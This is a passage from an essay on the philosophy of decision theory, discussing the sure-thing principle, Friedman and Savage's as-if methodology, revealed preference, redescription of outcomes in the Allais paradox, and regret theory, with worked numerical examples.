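Savage claimed that hardly any principle outside logic is accepted as readily as the sure-thing principle. This is partly a claim about people, so experiments can help test it. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted independence when shown it as a general rule. But a substantial minority of Humphrey and Kruse's participants chose against the sure-thing principle after reading an argument for it, and another group abandoned it after reading an argument against it. These results make it hard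 to maintain that everyone who thinks about the principle will come to accept it.

Whether people accept the independence axiom is a separate question from whether it is correct. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but many people refuse to believe this even after a careful explanation. Anyone can check the answer by playing the game a few hundred times and counting the wins, so their refusal isn't evidence that they are right. There is no comparable way to check independence, so we can only examine the arguments for and against it. The judgments of people who understand those arguments therefore carry more weight than they do for a probability puzzle, though they are still only as good as the reasons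 behind them.

Accepting and obeying the axioms isn't enough to make a person rational. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that an account of rational belief should distinguish well-founded judgments from arbitrary ones. Savage's axioms don't make this distinction. Someone who is certain, for no reason, that the next ball from Ellsberg's urn will be yellow can satisfy all of them.

Mongin recommends reviving the experiments of the 1970s for a purpose Allais had hinted at. Researchers would find out the reasons behind people's choices and use them to judge who is choosing rationally. They would then use those people's choices, rather than weighting everyone's equally, to help decide which theories are acceptable as norms. This would deal with the main weakness of Gilboa's definition, because people who hadn't understood the problem would no longer count in favor of violating the axiom.

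Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment is a rough test of this idea, although they didn't intend it as one. They gave participants a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 30%. People who dropped the axiom took 41 seconds to make their first click, compared with 28 seconds for those who changed their choices.

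If high scores identify the more rational people, independence loses some support among them. The test at least meets Allais's condition that people should be judged rational on grounds unrelated to their choices between gambles. But skill at short puzzles is only a small part of rationality, and the slower participants may have been confused rather than thoughtful.

Judging people by their reasons, as Mongin proposes, would be more informative than a test score but harder to do impartially. Suppose a participant says she took Gamble 1 because she wanted to be certain of a fortune, and Gamble 4 because certainty was no longer available. Allais would accept this as a good reason and count her as rational, while Savage would suspect she had missed the point of the ticket table and ask her to look at it again. The experimenter would have to take a side in their dispute before classifying her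 answer.

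## Friedman's "as if" method and the appeal to plausible axioms

An economist who only wants to predict people's choices may not have to decide whether their reasons are good. In a 1948 paper, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage treated expected utility theory as a hypothesis about behavior, and argued that how people make up their minds is irrelevant to whether it is true. In a 1952 paper, they argued that the appeal of the axioms is itself evidence about what people do. With this less familiar argument, they explicitly tried to infer how people will choose from how one should choose.

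### One curve for insurance and lottery tickets

The 1948 paper starts from the puzzle that many people buy both house insurance and lottery tickets. With insurance, they accept a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one, while with a lottery ticket they accept a likely small loss for a small chance of a large gain.

Earlier economists, such as Alfred Marshall, believed that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. This makes the utility curve concave, meaning that it gets flatter as money increases. An expected utility maximizer with such a curve would refuse even a fair bet. Since people do gamble, Marshall gave up the idea that they maximize utility when they take risks.

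Friedman and Savage instead dropped the assumption that the utility curve is concave throughout. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, describes their curve as concave at low incomes, then convex (getting steeper), then concave again. The convex stretch could represent gains that would lift a household into a higher social class.

| Wealth in dollars | Utility |
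|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 |
| 29,000 | 99 |
| 30,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 250 |

Suppose a man has 30,000 dollars, including a house worth 20,000 that has a 4% chance of burning down. Full insurance costs 1,000 dollars and leaves him with a utility of 99. Without it, his utility is 100 if the house survives and 50 if it burns down, so his expected utility is 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 50 = 98. He therefore buys the insurance, even though his average loss without it is only 800 dollars.

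Suppose he can instead spend the 1,000 dollars on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 71,000. His expected utility with the ticket is 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 250, or about 100.5, compared with 100 if he keeps his money. So he buys the ticket too, although its average payout is only 710 dollars.

The curve has to flatten again at the top because lotteries typically have more than one prize. If it kept getting steeper, ticket buyers would prefer one $142,000 prize to two $71,000 prizes, and organizers would have no reason to divide the money.

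Friedman and Savage called their paper a "crude empirical test" and concluded that the facts about insurance and gambling were consistent with the theory. But they had chosen the utility curve to fit those facts. Friedman later wrote that a hypothesis consistent with the known evidence still has to be tested against facts nobody had observed when it was proposed.

The curve fit other facts less well. Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that it implies people with the highest incomes never gamble. It also implies that someone in the middle of the convex stretch would welcome a fair bet that leaves them either much richer or much poorer. Friedman and Savage thought that most people's incomes lie outside this stretch, but the prediction is no more believable for those inside it. The behavioral economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler later credited Markowitz with showing that such curves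 lead to "a host of patently false predictions".

Going back to Marshall's concave curve doesn't solve the problem. In *A note on concave utility functions*, Monti, Grant and Osherson (2005) derived a prediction from concave utility about bets at any fixed level of wealth, and found that people's choices didn't match it.

### The billiard player

Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance, and that few people know the odds or could calculate an expected utility. They replied with the as-if claim, which requires only that people behave as if they knew the odds and compared expected utilities. In their view, the validity of the hypothesis depends solely on whether it yields accurate enough predictions about the class of decisions it is meant for, not on what people say about their own thinking or what psychologists discover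 about it.

They gave the example of an expert billiard player. We could probably predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematical formulas for the best directions, judges angles accurately by eye and calculates instantly. No player does this, but we trust the prediction because a player who couldn't somehow get much the same results wouldn't be an expert.

Friedman used the example again in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". According to a later book with the same title, the essay is the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics.

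Another example in the essay concerns the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum,

s = ½gt²

where *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. A ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as the formula implies, although there is air all around it. A feather doesn't, and neither does a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet. Friedman thought it pointless to ask whether the air pressure is close enough to zero, because the answer depends on what is falling and how far. The useful task is to find out where the formula works, and he considered a statement of where it works to be part of the hypothesis.

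The claim that people behave as if they maximize expected utility is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which people and which decisions it covers. Savage likewise wrote in *Psychological Probabilities* that the theory must be judged by experimental tests. He expected it to fail in many contexts because its psychological assumptions were naive. Conversations with Friedman and Savage led the statistician Frederick Mosteller to run an early experiment at Harvard in 1948 and 1949 that measured people's utility for small amounts of real money.

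In the 1953 essay, Friedman held that a theory's assumptions can be an economical way to state it, can help specify where it applies, and can sometimes provide an indirect test of it. Readers still often take the essay to mean that assumptions never matter. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that economists have seriously misread the essay, and that several of its statements, taken together, don't fit any of the usual readings.

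### Objections to as-if reasoning

A critic in Evonomics objects that the billiard argument is circular and "tells us nothing about billiard players". The complaint is partly right, because we call players experts when they make good shots, and so we already know that experts play well. But the argument still has some content, because a player's past success is a good reason to expect future success.

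Buyers of insurance have no record of success comparable to an expert billiard player's. Nobody has to pass a test of skill before taking out a policy, and most people buy insurance too rarely to learn much from the results. We also know what a billiard player is trying to do before we watch him play, whereas Friedman and Savage had to infer what people were trying to maximize from the choices they wanted to explain. This makes their theory's good fit with those choices less impressive.

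A model that predicts well can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the billiard player moves to a table with much slower cloth. A player who knew the formulas and the properties of the new cloth would adjust at once, while one who relied on practiced habits would miss for a while. Both accounts of the player predict the same shots on the old table, so we can't infer from correct predictions there what will happen on the new one.

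An example in Friedman's essay shows the same problem, although he drew a different conclusion from it. He proposed that leaves are arranged on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move immediately to any free position. He thought the leaves' inability to move had no bearing on where this hypothesis works. That seems wrong. If a new building shades one side of the tree, leaves that could move would do so the same day, whereas real foliage changes only as new leaves grow and old ones die. Friedman preferred the explanation that leaves grow more densely where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory. This explanation would also lead us to expect a delay.

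Friedman accepted that a hypothesis that works for one purpose may not work for another. A hypothesis about monopoly might correctly predict how firms set prices without predicting whether there is enough evidence to convict them of conspiracy. Success with the first prediction should make us somewhat more confident about the second, but how much more depends on how closely the two are related.

An as-if theorist can reasonably reply that a full account of people's thinking is rarely available, and that a simple formula is often good enough. An insurance company may need only such a formula to predict how a small price increase will affect sales. Relying on the formula is riskier when the company launches a new kind of policy, because there are no past sales to show that it still works.

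Another objection is that a claim about behavior alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. A formula can predict a person's choices even if they have no utility function in their head, and Moscati notes that there is still no consensus about whether utility functions correspond to anything in the mind. This objection doesn't count against someone who makes only the as-if claim, but it does count against anyone who starts with that claim and then explains choices by the utilities that supposedly caused them. Even if the formula predicts a person's choices, they might not choose better by calculating, just as the billiard player might not improve by studying mechanics.

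### Plausible axioms as indirect evidence

In 1952 Friedman and Savage had little direct evidence about how well the theory predicted decisions such as buying insurance. They therefore looked for indirect evidence from other kinds of behavior, and found it mainly in the plausibility of the axioms, which they called postulates. Their 1948 paper had listed three assumptions, but Samuelson pointed out in 1950 that these were not equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. By 1952 the axioms had become central to the argument.

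In *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, Starmer (2004) finds two versions of the argument in the 1952 paper. The first appeals to casual observation. The axioms are logically equivalent to the claim that people maximize expected utility, but they suggest many consequences that are easier to check. Friedman and Savage wrote that this had given the theory many chances to be contradicted, and that it had repeatedly survived.

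Starmer doubts that everyday life provides many such chances. Most of the axioms concern consistency between choices, so a single choice can't violate them. If we see a woman choose A over B and B over C, we can test transitivity only if we also see her choose between A and C, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

"Casual observation" may include imagining how one would choose, but imagined choices aren't independent tests of the axioms. Someone who has decided that they would never knowingly violate transitivity will tend to imagine themselves obeying it.

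In the second version of the argument, Friedman and Savage try to connect the norm with behavior. They go through the axioms, especially independence, to persuade the reader that each is a principle "he would not deliberately violate". They then say that this appeal gives "some reason for supposing that people do actually tend to avoid flagrant violation".

This is in tension with their earlier paper, which dismissed people's opinions about their own choices as irrelevant. Friedman evidently saw no conflict, since his 1953 essay cites the 1952 paper as an example of an indirect test. If the axioms are predictions about behavior, observing people obey them is evidence for the theory, but finding an axiom appealing is not the same as observing people obey it.

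### The missing premise

Starmer makes the gap explicit with two propositions about an agent and some axiom:

- P1: the agent accepts the axiom and believes they would never break it on purpose.
- P2: the agent's actual choices probably conform to the axiom.

P1 is about what the agent approves of, and P2 is about what they do. The two are compatible, but P2 doesn't follow from P1. A man may sincerely believe that he should never eat after midnight and still do it most nights. To get from one to the other, Friedman and Savage need a further premise:

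- P3: agents rarely act against principles they believe they would never break on purpose.

P3 is a linking premise, an empirical claim that connects a norm with behavior. Even if someone proved that independence is a requirement of rationality, we would still need evidence that people meet such requirements before we could predict that anyone will obey it. Other linking premises are possible, for example that competition eliminates those who violate the norm, but they are also empirical claims and need evidence.

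Starmer considers two ways of supporting P3. One is a theory of the mind in which people's beliefs about how they should choose control how they do choose. Relying on it would abandon the as-if method, since expected utility theory would then depend on a claim about mental processes. The psychological models Starmer cites also tend to count against this theory of the mind. In some, people trade accuracy against effort, and in others they use simple rules of thumb. Neither kind gives much reason to expect choices as consistent as the axioms require.

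The other way is to treat P3 as a bare generalization about behavior. This fits Friedman's method better, but then we have to check whether it is true.

### Testing the premise

Starmer's first counterexample is Savage, who accepted independence and still violated it in Allais's problems. This counts against P3 even if Savage was wrong to accept independence, because P3 concerns whatever principles people accept. But it is only one case, and P3 allows for exceptions.

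The second counterexample involves "description invariance," the principle that people's preferences should not change when someone describes the same options in different words. Hardly anyone disputes this principle. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths.

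| Description | Certain program | Risky program | Chose the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. If the groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently with the other wording. Students, university teachers and doctors showed similar patterns.

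Some participants may have read "200 people are saved" as "at least 200". If so, the two groups faced different options, and choosing differently wasn't inconsistent. This might explain part of the result, but it is a less natural explanation of the lung cancer study described earlier, where people read detailed figures for both treatments and the wording still changed many of their answers.

The disease problem is also limited as a test of P3 because Tversky and Kahneman didn't first ask participants whether they accepted description invariance. Starmer assumes that almost everyone would accept it, which seems safe, but P1 is still only an assumption about these participants. The later experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck and others did ask people which axioms they accepted, and their results also count against P3.

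### "Some reason" and "flagrant violation"

The best defense of Friedman and Savage is that they claimed much less than P3. They said only that an axiom's appeal gives "some reason" to expect people to obey it and that people avoid "flagrant" violations. Nobody in the disease experiment could have noticed a violation, since each person saw only one description. Savage's conflict was also hard to see until he wrote out the tickets, and he then changed his choice.

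The claim is plausible for some principles if a flagrant violation is one that a person can easily recognize. For example, few people would knowingly choose a 20% chance of $100 over a 30% chance of the same prize. The claim is more doubtful for independence, because many participants in the later experiments kept choices that violated the axiom even after seeing the two side by side.

How strong "some reason" is depends on whether we compare people or principles. If accepting an axiom is evidence about an individual's behavior, people who accept it should obey it more often than people who don't, but the later experiments found no such difference. Comparing principles, we would surely expect people to obey transitivity more often than its reverse, probably partly because transitivity makes sense to them. An axiom's appeal may therefore help us rule out absurd hypotheses about behavior, but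 it doesn't show whether people obey the axiom closely enough for the theory to predict well.

The weaker claim also provides less support than Friedman and Savage wanted for predictions about decisions such as gambling and insurance. People who avoid obvious violations of the axioms may still make many that aren't obvious. For example, someone who renews an insurance policy in March and buys a lottery ticket in June has no particular reason to compare the two choices, and would probably not notice if together they violated an axiom.

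Starmer notes that Friedman and Savage must have intended a substantive claim, because they wanted to use the appeal of the axioms as evidence. He doesn't think they succeeded. Jallais and colleagues contrast Friedman and Savage with Bernoulli, who argued in the opposite direction, from the behavior of successful merchants to a norm.

### Norms in the choice of descriptive theories

Starmer thinks economists kept treating normative appeal as if it were evidence long after 1952. One of his examples concerns the uneven probability weights in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The weights can explain the Allais pattern, but they can also imply that people will prefer a dominated lottery.

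Suppose someone gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.15 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.10. A ticket with a 10% chance of 100 dollars is worth 0.15 × u(100). A ticket with a 5% chance of 100 dollars and a separate 5% chance of 99 dollars is worth 0.10 × u(100) + 0.10 × u(99), which is larger for any ordinary utility function. So this person prefers the second ticket, although it is plainly worse.

Several leading theorists thought a theory was fatally flawed if it allowed people to choose dominated options, even though there was evidence that people sometimes do. Kahneman and Tversky had tried to avoid the problem by assuming that people first discard any dominated option they notice. The economist John Quiggin objected that this assumption allowed violations of transitivity, which he called an "undesirable result".

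Intransitivity would certainly be undesirable in a theory of how people should choose, but in a descriptive theory it is a prediction to test. Starmer allows that a commitment to principles such as transitivity may help a field by giving its researchers a common framework, as long as they don't mistake the commitment for evidence. When he tested for the violations of transitivity that Kahneman and Tversky's theory implied, he found strong evidence of them.

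## Revealed preference and whether a choice can be wrong

Friedman and Savage set aside what goes on in people's heads because they thought it irrelevant to prediction. Many economists have gone further and defined preference in terms of choice. On this view, a person prefers tea to coffee if they choose tea when they could have coffee, or would choose it if offered both. Savage claimed to have corrected an error, but if his preferences were nothing more than his choices, it is unclear what he could have been wrong about.

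### Samuelson's shopper

The idea of revealed preference goes back to a paper Samuelson published in 1938. Economists at the time used people's preferences, which nobody could observe, to explain what they bought. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that Samuelson wanted to reach the same conclusions about demand from conditions on purchases alone.

Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and loaves of bread 2 dollars. A woman buys 4 apples and 3 loaves for 10 dollars, although she could have had 6 apples and 2 loaves for the same money. Her choice "reveals" a preference for the basket with more bread. The next week apples cost 2 dollars and loaves 1 dollar. She buys 6 apples and 2 loaves for 14 dollars, although the first week's basket would have cost only 11. Now she has revealed the opposite preference. Samuelson's main condition rules out this pair of choices, and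 an economist can check whether she has violated it without asking her what she likes.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added further conditions and showed that anyone who meets them buys as if they were maximizing a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use these methods to estimate a utility function from observed choices and to predict others. The same approach extends to expected utility theory, where utilities and probabilities summarize someone's choices between lotteries.

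People who defend revealed preference may be making any of three claims:

- Choices are evidence of preferences.
- Economists should use no other evidence.
- Preferences are nothing but patterns of choice.

Hardly anyone disputes that choices are evidence. The other two claims are controversial, and an economist could accept the restriction on evidence without believing that preferences are only patterns of choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, draw a comparison with archaeologists, who dig up pots and pans to find out how people lived. They add that the word "revealed" suggests a choice is evidence of something other than itself.

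In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that other sciences have often found new kinds of evidence, and that economists have no good reason to rule this out in advance. Even if choices were the only evidence, it wouldn't follow that there are no mental states behind them.

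### Preferences as states of mind

On the mental reading, preferences, utilities and degrees of belief are real states that cause people's choices. Dietrich and List argue for this reading by analogy with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories refer to them. The best theories of choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that these exist too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

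That proviso matters for expected utility theory because the choices Allais and Ellsberg described are reasons to doubt that the theory accurately describes how people choose, and therefore that people have the exact utilities it attributes to them. But those choices don't cast doubt on preferences in general, since rival theories such as prospect theory also refer to preferences.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defines a preference as a person's total comparative evaluation of their options, is among those who object that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In one example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) answers that economists should describe options in a way that fits the person's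 beliefs. Under that description, Sam chose avocado cream, and preference can still be defined in terms of choice. This answer works, but it means that nobody can discover Sam's preferences just by watching Sam eat.

Critics also object that if preferring tea is the same thing as choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that not all explanations have to identify causes, and that we can also explain a choice by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. This does explain the choice, but it leaves out the cause, which is what most people want to know when they ask why someone did something.

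Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the need to explain choices instead favors treating a model's preferences as summaries of choice. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices look inconsistent. A useful model must describe the outcomes in more detail, such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting", and perhaps also include how much coffee is left and whether she is in a hurry. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes toward outcomes described in such detail. Her choices are explained by her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm, neither of which is a preference in the model. Treating the model's preferences as summaries of choice also lets economists apply it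 to rats and pigeons without guessing how the animals think.

Beck replies that a mental reading can be just as general if it defines a mental state by the role it plays and leaves open what goes on inside. Thoma still seems right that nobody has a ready-made ranking of thousands of detailed outcomes. But detailed outcomes cause trouble on either reading, because the more we include in an outcome's description, the harder it is to find any inconsistency.

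### Advice and error if preferences are choices

If preferences are only summaries of choice, no single choice can go against them. Suppose Savage had chosen Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 without ever considering the other two. His choice would show that he preferred Gamble 4. An inconsistency takes at least two choices and doesn't show which of them should change, as in Savage's radio example. Dietrich and colleagues describe a person who chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, and who could become consistent by giving up any one of the three choices.

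If preference means what a person would normally choose, a particular choice can sometimes be a mistake. A woman who presses the wrong button on a vending machine has departed from her usual pattern. But to call this a mistake rather than a change of taste, we need some idea of what she was trying to buy.

The instruction "maximize your expected utility" also becomes mostly pointless. People whose choices satisfy the axioms already follow it, and those who choose Gambles 1 and 4 have no utility function over sums of money to maximize. The only advice left is to be consistent. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes the objection that this advice is too weak, because it doesn't restrict what people choose in new situations. For example, a man whose earlier choices have nothing to do with living abroad can accept or refuse a job there without being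 inconsistent.

The objection goes a little too far. Decision analysts use a client's answers to simple questions to work out which choice in a complicated case would be consistent with them, so requiring consistency can give guidance. But that guidance is no more reliable than the simple answers. If preferences are just choices, it is hard to see why the client should trust the simple choices more than the complicated one, which is the difficulty Savage faced with his hundred tickets.

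### Advice and error if preferences are mental

If preferences are states of mind, a person can want one thing and choose another because of haste, confusion or weakness of will. A single choice can then be wrong by the person's own standards. Expected utility theory can also guide people, because they can consult their desires and beliefs before they choose. It can also explain what they did.

The drawback is that we can no longer test the theory by observing choices alone. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely, or he may not mind getting wet. If his choices between lotteries are inconsistent, his preferences may violate the axioms, or he may have failed to act on preferences that satisfy them.

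In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who can choose between a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and the small apple are left. No fixed ranking of the apples fits both choices, but both make sense because the guest is too polite to take the biggest apple available. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain that Sen used such examples to show that rationality involves more than formal conditions on choices. We can't tell whether the guest is inconsistent until we know what the guest is trying to do. Someone who simply wants the host's approval might make the same choices, so to learn the motive we might have to ask, or see what the guest does when dining alone.

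The mental reading also weakens the argument for expected utility as a norm. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who took 3,000 dollars over an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing, is a woman whose desire for money is exactly proportional to the amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, she wants 3,000 dollars with strength 0.3 and 10,000 dollars with strength 1. She is cautious, so she ranks lotteries by the average of the square root of her desire. Her preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the theorem gives the 3,000 dollars a utility of about 0.55. But she doesn't maximize the average strength of her desires, which is 0.5 for the gamble and 0.3 for the certain sum. So the axioms can't show that she ought to maximize that average.

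Okasha (2016) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the mental reading is better for describing choices, but that the normative use of the theory needs the behavioral reading. The cautious woman's case is one reason to agree. It also shows why it is risky to move from "people should maximize expected utility" to "people will", since anyone who defends the norm by the axioms and then explains behavior by real strengths of desire has changed the meaning of "utility".

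### Redescribing the outcomes

Sen's guest chooses consistently if we describe the options as "the largest apple" and "the next largest". Philosophers have also redescribed options to defend expected utility theory against the Allais paradox. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) note that Richard Bradley largely endorses this strategy in a 2017 book.

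In Allais's problems, someone who takes Gamble 2 and wins nothing has passed up a sure 500,000 dollars, unlike someone who takes Gamble 4 and wins nothing. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. The numbers below are made up.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| 2,500,000 dollars | 1.5 |
| 500,000 dollars | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing, having passed up a sure 500,000 dollars | −10 |

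The expected utilities are now

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.94
- Gamble 3: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- Gamble 4: 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15

So on the new description, a person who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 maximizes expected utility and doesn't violate independence. The earlier argument against this assumed that Gambles 2 and 4 contain the same ticket, but the tickets now differ because losing means something different in each gamble.

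But this works for any behavior. For the person who chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, we can assign a utility of 1 to "*x* when the alternative was *y*", "*y* when the alternative was *z*" and "*z* when the alternative was *x*", and 0 to everything else. More generally, we can include the whole situation in the description of each outcome, then assign 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to whatever else they could have done. Even someone who chose by rolling dice would then have maximized expected utility.

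Without some limit on redescription, the claim that a person maximizes the expected value of some utility function is true of everyone. It predicts nothing and gives no advice, because no choice could conflict with it. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that in that case the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Critics have raised the same point against arguments that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

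Redescription is also difficult to reconcile with the representation theorem, which requires preferences over every possible lottery. One such lottery would give "nothing, having passed up a sure 500,000 dollars" to someone who was never offered a sure 500,000 dollars. Nobody could face that option, so it is hard to say what a preference about it would be, especially if preferences are choices.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, accept a similar drawback. They let an outcome include what would have happened under the other options, and ask the decision maker to rank even policies that nobody could carry out. They prove that preferences over these richer outcomes can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms even when preferences over the actual results do not.

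An example they discuss shows that a preference can satisfy the axioms in this way without being sensible. A man has to play Russian roulette with one of two guns, which kill with probabilities 1/6 and 1/7. He gives a value of 1 to surviving with the deadlier gun when the safer one would have killed him, ½ to surviving with the safer gun when the deadlier one would have killed him, and 0 to every other outcome. If the two guns' results are independent, the deadlier gun has an expected value of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so he picks the deadlier gun.

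Koch and colleagues point out that the same numbers look reasonable for a judge deciding whether to release a defendant or impose cash bail. In their example, bail slightly lowers the chance of another arrest, but the judge may think that causing an arrest by imposing bail is worse than failing to prevent one by releasing the defendant. The man and the judge have the same formal preferences, and we approve only of the judge's because we think the judge has a reason to care about the difference.

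### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a rule based on this kind of judgment, that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer "*x* when the alternative was *y*" to "*x* when the alternative was *z*", so under this rule both count as *x*, and the person with the circular choices violates transitivity. Sen's guest, who has a reason to care about being polite, does not violate anything.

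The rule doesn't settle the dispute between Allais and Savage. The Allais pattern violates independence if it is irrational to feel worse about losing because one passed up a certain fortune, but may not if this regret is rational. Someone unsure whether rationality requires independence now has to decide whether the regret is rational, which may not be any easier.

It is tolerable for the normative theory to depend on judgments about what it is rational to care about, since such judgments are its subject. It is much stranger for a descriptive theory to depend on them. Suppose a man pays extra to avoid lottery tickets with the number 13, although he knows they are as likely to win as any others. If it is irrational to care about the number, winning with ticket 13 is the same outcome as winning with ticket 14, and he violates expected utility theory. But a company that wants to predict which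 tickets he will buy should treat the two as different. And two researchers who observe the same purchases but disagree about whether his superstition is rational will also disagree about whether the purchases refute the theory.

Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" in Broome's rule ambiguous. It could mean that a preference fits the person's other desires and beliefs, or that those desires and beliefs are themselves justified. On the stricter meaning, we would have to decide whether politeness is a good practice before we could tell whether Sen's guest is consistent. They also endorse an objection by the philosopher James Dreier. Even if regret would be a good reason for choosing Gambles 1 and 4, a particular person may have chosen them for some other reason, or for none. That person's choices are still a violation, even if someone else could have made them for a good reason.

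Dreier's work suggests a rule of distinguishing outcomes only when the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available rules, but they doubt that researchers could apply it to Allais's problems. A man may say he avoided Gamble 2 because he would have regretted losing. It doesn't follow that he divides up the outcomes as the theorist does, or that he would understand the question if someone asked him.

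Whether this rule limits anything also depends on what preferences are. If they are only patterns of choice, any odd choice can serve as proof that the person distinguishes the outcomes, and the theory again rules nothing out. The rule limits something only if there is some other way to find out what people prefer. A defender of expected utility who relies on it therefore has to treat preferences as mental states and give up the idea that choices alone can test the theory.

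### Making regret into a theory

Baccelli and Mongin mainly object that redescriptions are too casual. Defenders usually add regret to only one outcome, but someone who takes Gamble 1 and then draws one of tickets 2–11 has missed out on 2,500,000 dollars and might well regret that too. The redescribed axiom also survives only because it no longer applies to Allais's problems, so it does not explain why people choose as they do. Baccelli and Mongin propose that defenders develop the redescription into a full theory of regret or disappointment and see whether it still reconciles the axiom with people's choices.

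Theories of regret compare what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. In Savage's arrangement of the hundred tickets, a person who draws ticket 1 after choosing Gamble 2 misses the 500,000 dollars that Gamble 1 would have paid, and a person who draws it after choosing Gamble 4 misses the same amount from Gamble 3. The possible regrets also match on every other ticket. So such a theory satisfies the sure-thing principle and predicts that people will choose Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4. It can produce the Allais pattern if separate draws determine the two gambles' prizes, as some regret theorists assume, but then the principle fails.

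A person is disappointed when a gamble pays less than it might have paid on other tickets. Gamble 2 pays 695,000 dollars on average and Gamble 4 pays 250,000, so winning nothing is more disappointing in Gamble 2. If large disappointments hurt far more than small ones, people may well choose Gambles 1 and 4. But then the tickets on which both options pay the same affect the choice, which the sure-thing principle forbids. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a developed theory can keep the principle or produce the Allais pattern, but not both.

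A defender could reply that disappointment breaks the principle only if outcomes are sums of money. If outcomes include the disappointment, the formula for expected utility can stay as it is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would prefer to keep the simple formula and constrain the utility function, though he allows that revising the formula may be more convenient for some purposes.

I think Schwarz's approach escapes the charge of emptiness as long as the constraints are specific. A theorist might require, for example, that equal shortfalls from a gamble's average always reduce utility by the same amount. Choices among other gambles could then refute the theory. But they would refute a hypothesis about how disappointment works, which the axioms of expected utility theory don't imply. Someone could accept every axiom as a norm without having any reason to believe the hypothesis.

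## Behavioral economics: a new descriptive theory beside the old norm

One can keep expected utility theory unchanged as a standard and write a separate theory of what people do, instead of adding disappointment or regret to the outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did this in 1979 with prospect theory. Their paper became a founding text of behavioral economics, which uses psychology to explain economic behavior.

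Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the departures from expected utility theory they described lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", such as intransitive preferences and dominated choices. They thought people normally correct these when they notice them, but often don't get the chance to notice. Dietrich and colleagues remark that Savage said something very similar about his own choice, except that he described how he corrected himself. Kahneman and Tversky's view that people normally correct themselves now looks optimistic, since people in the later experiments left many of their violations uncorrected.

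### Why one theory could not do both jobs

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) argued that no theory of choice could be both a good norm and an accurate description. They ranked four rules behind expected utility theory from easiest to hardest to reject as norms: "cancellation" (their name for the idea behind independence and the sure-thing principle), transitivity, dominance, and the rule that wording should make no difference.

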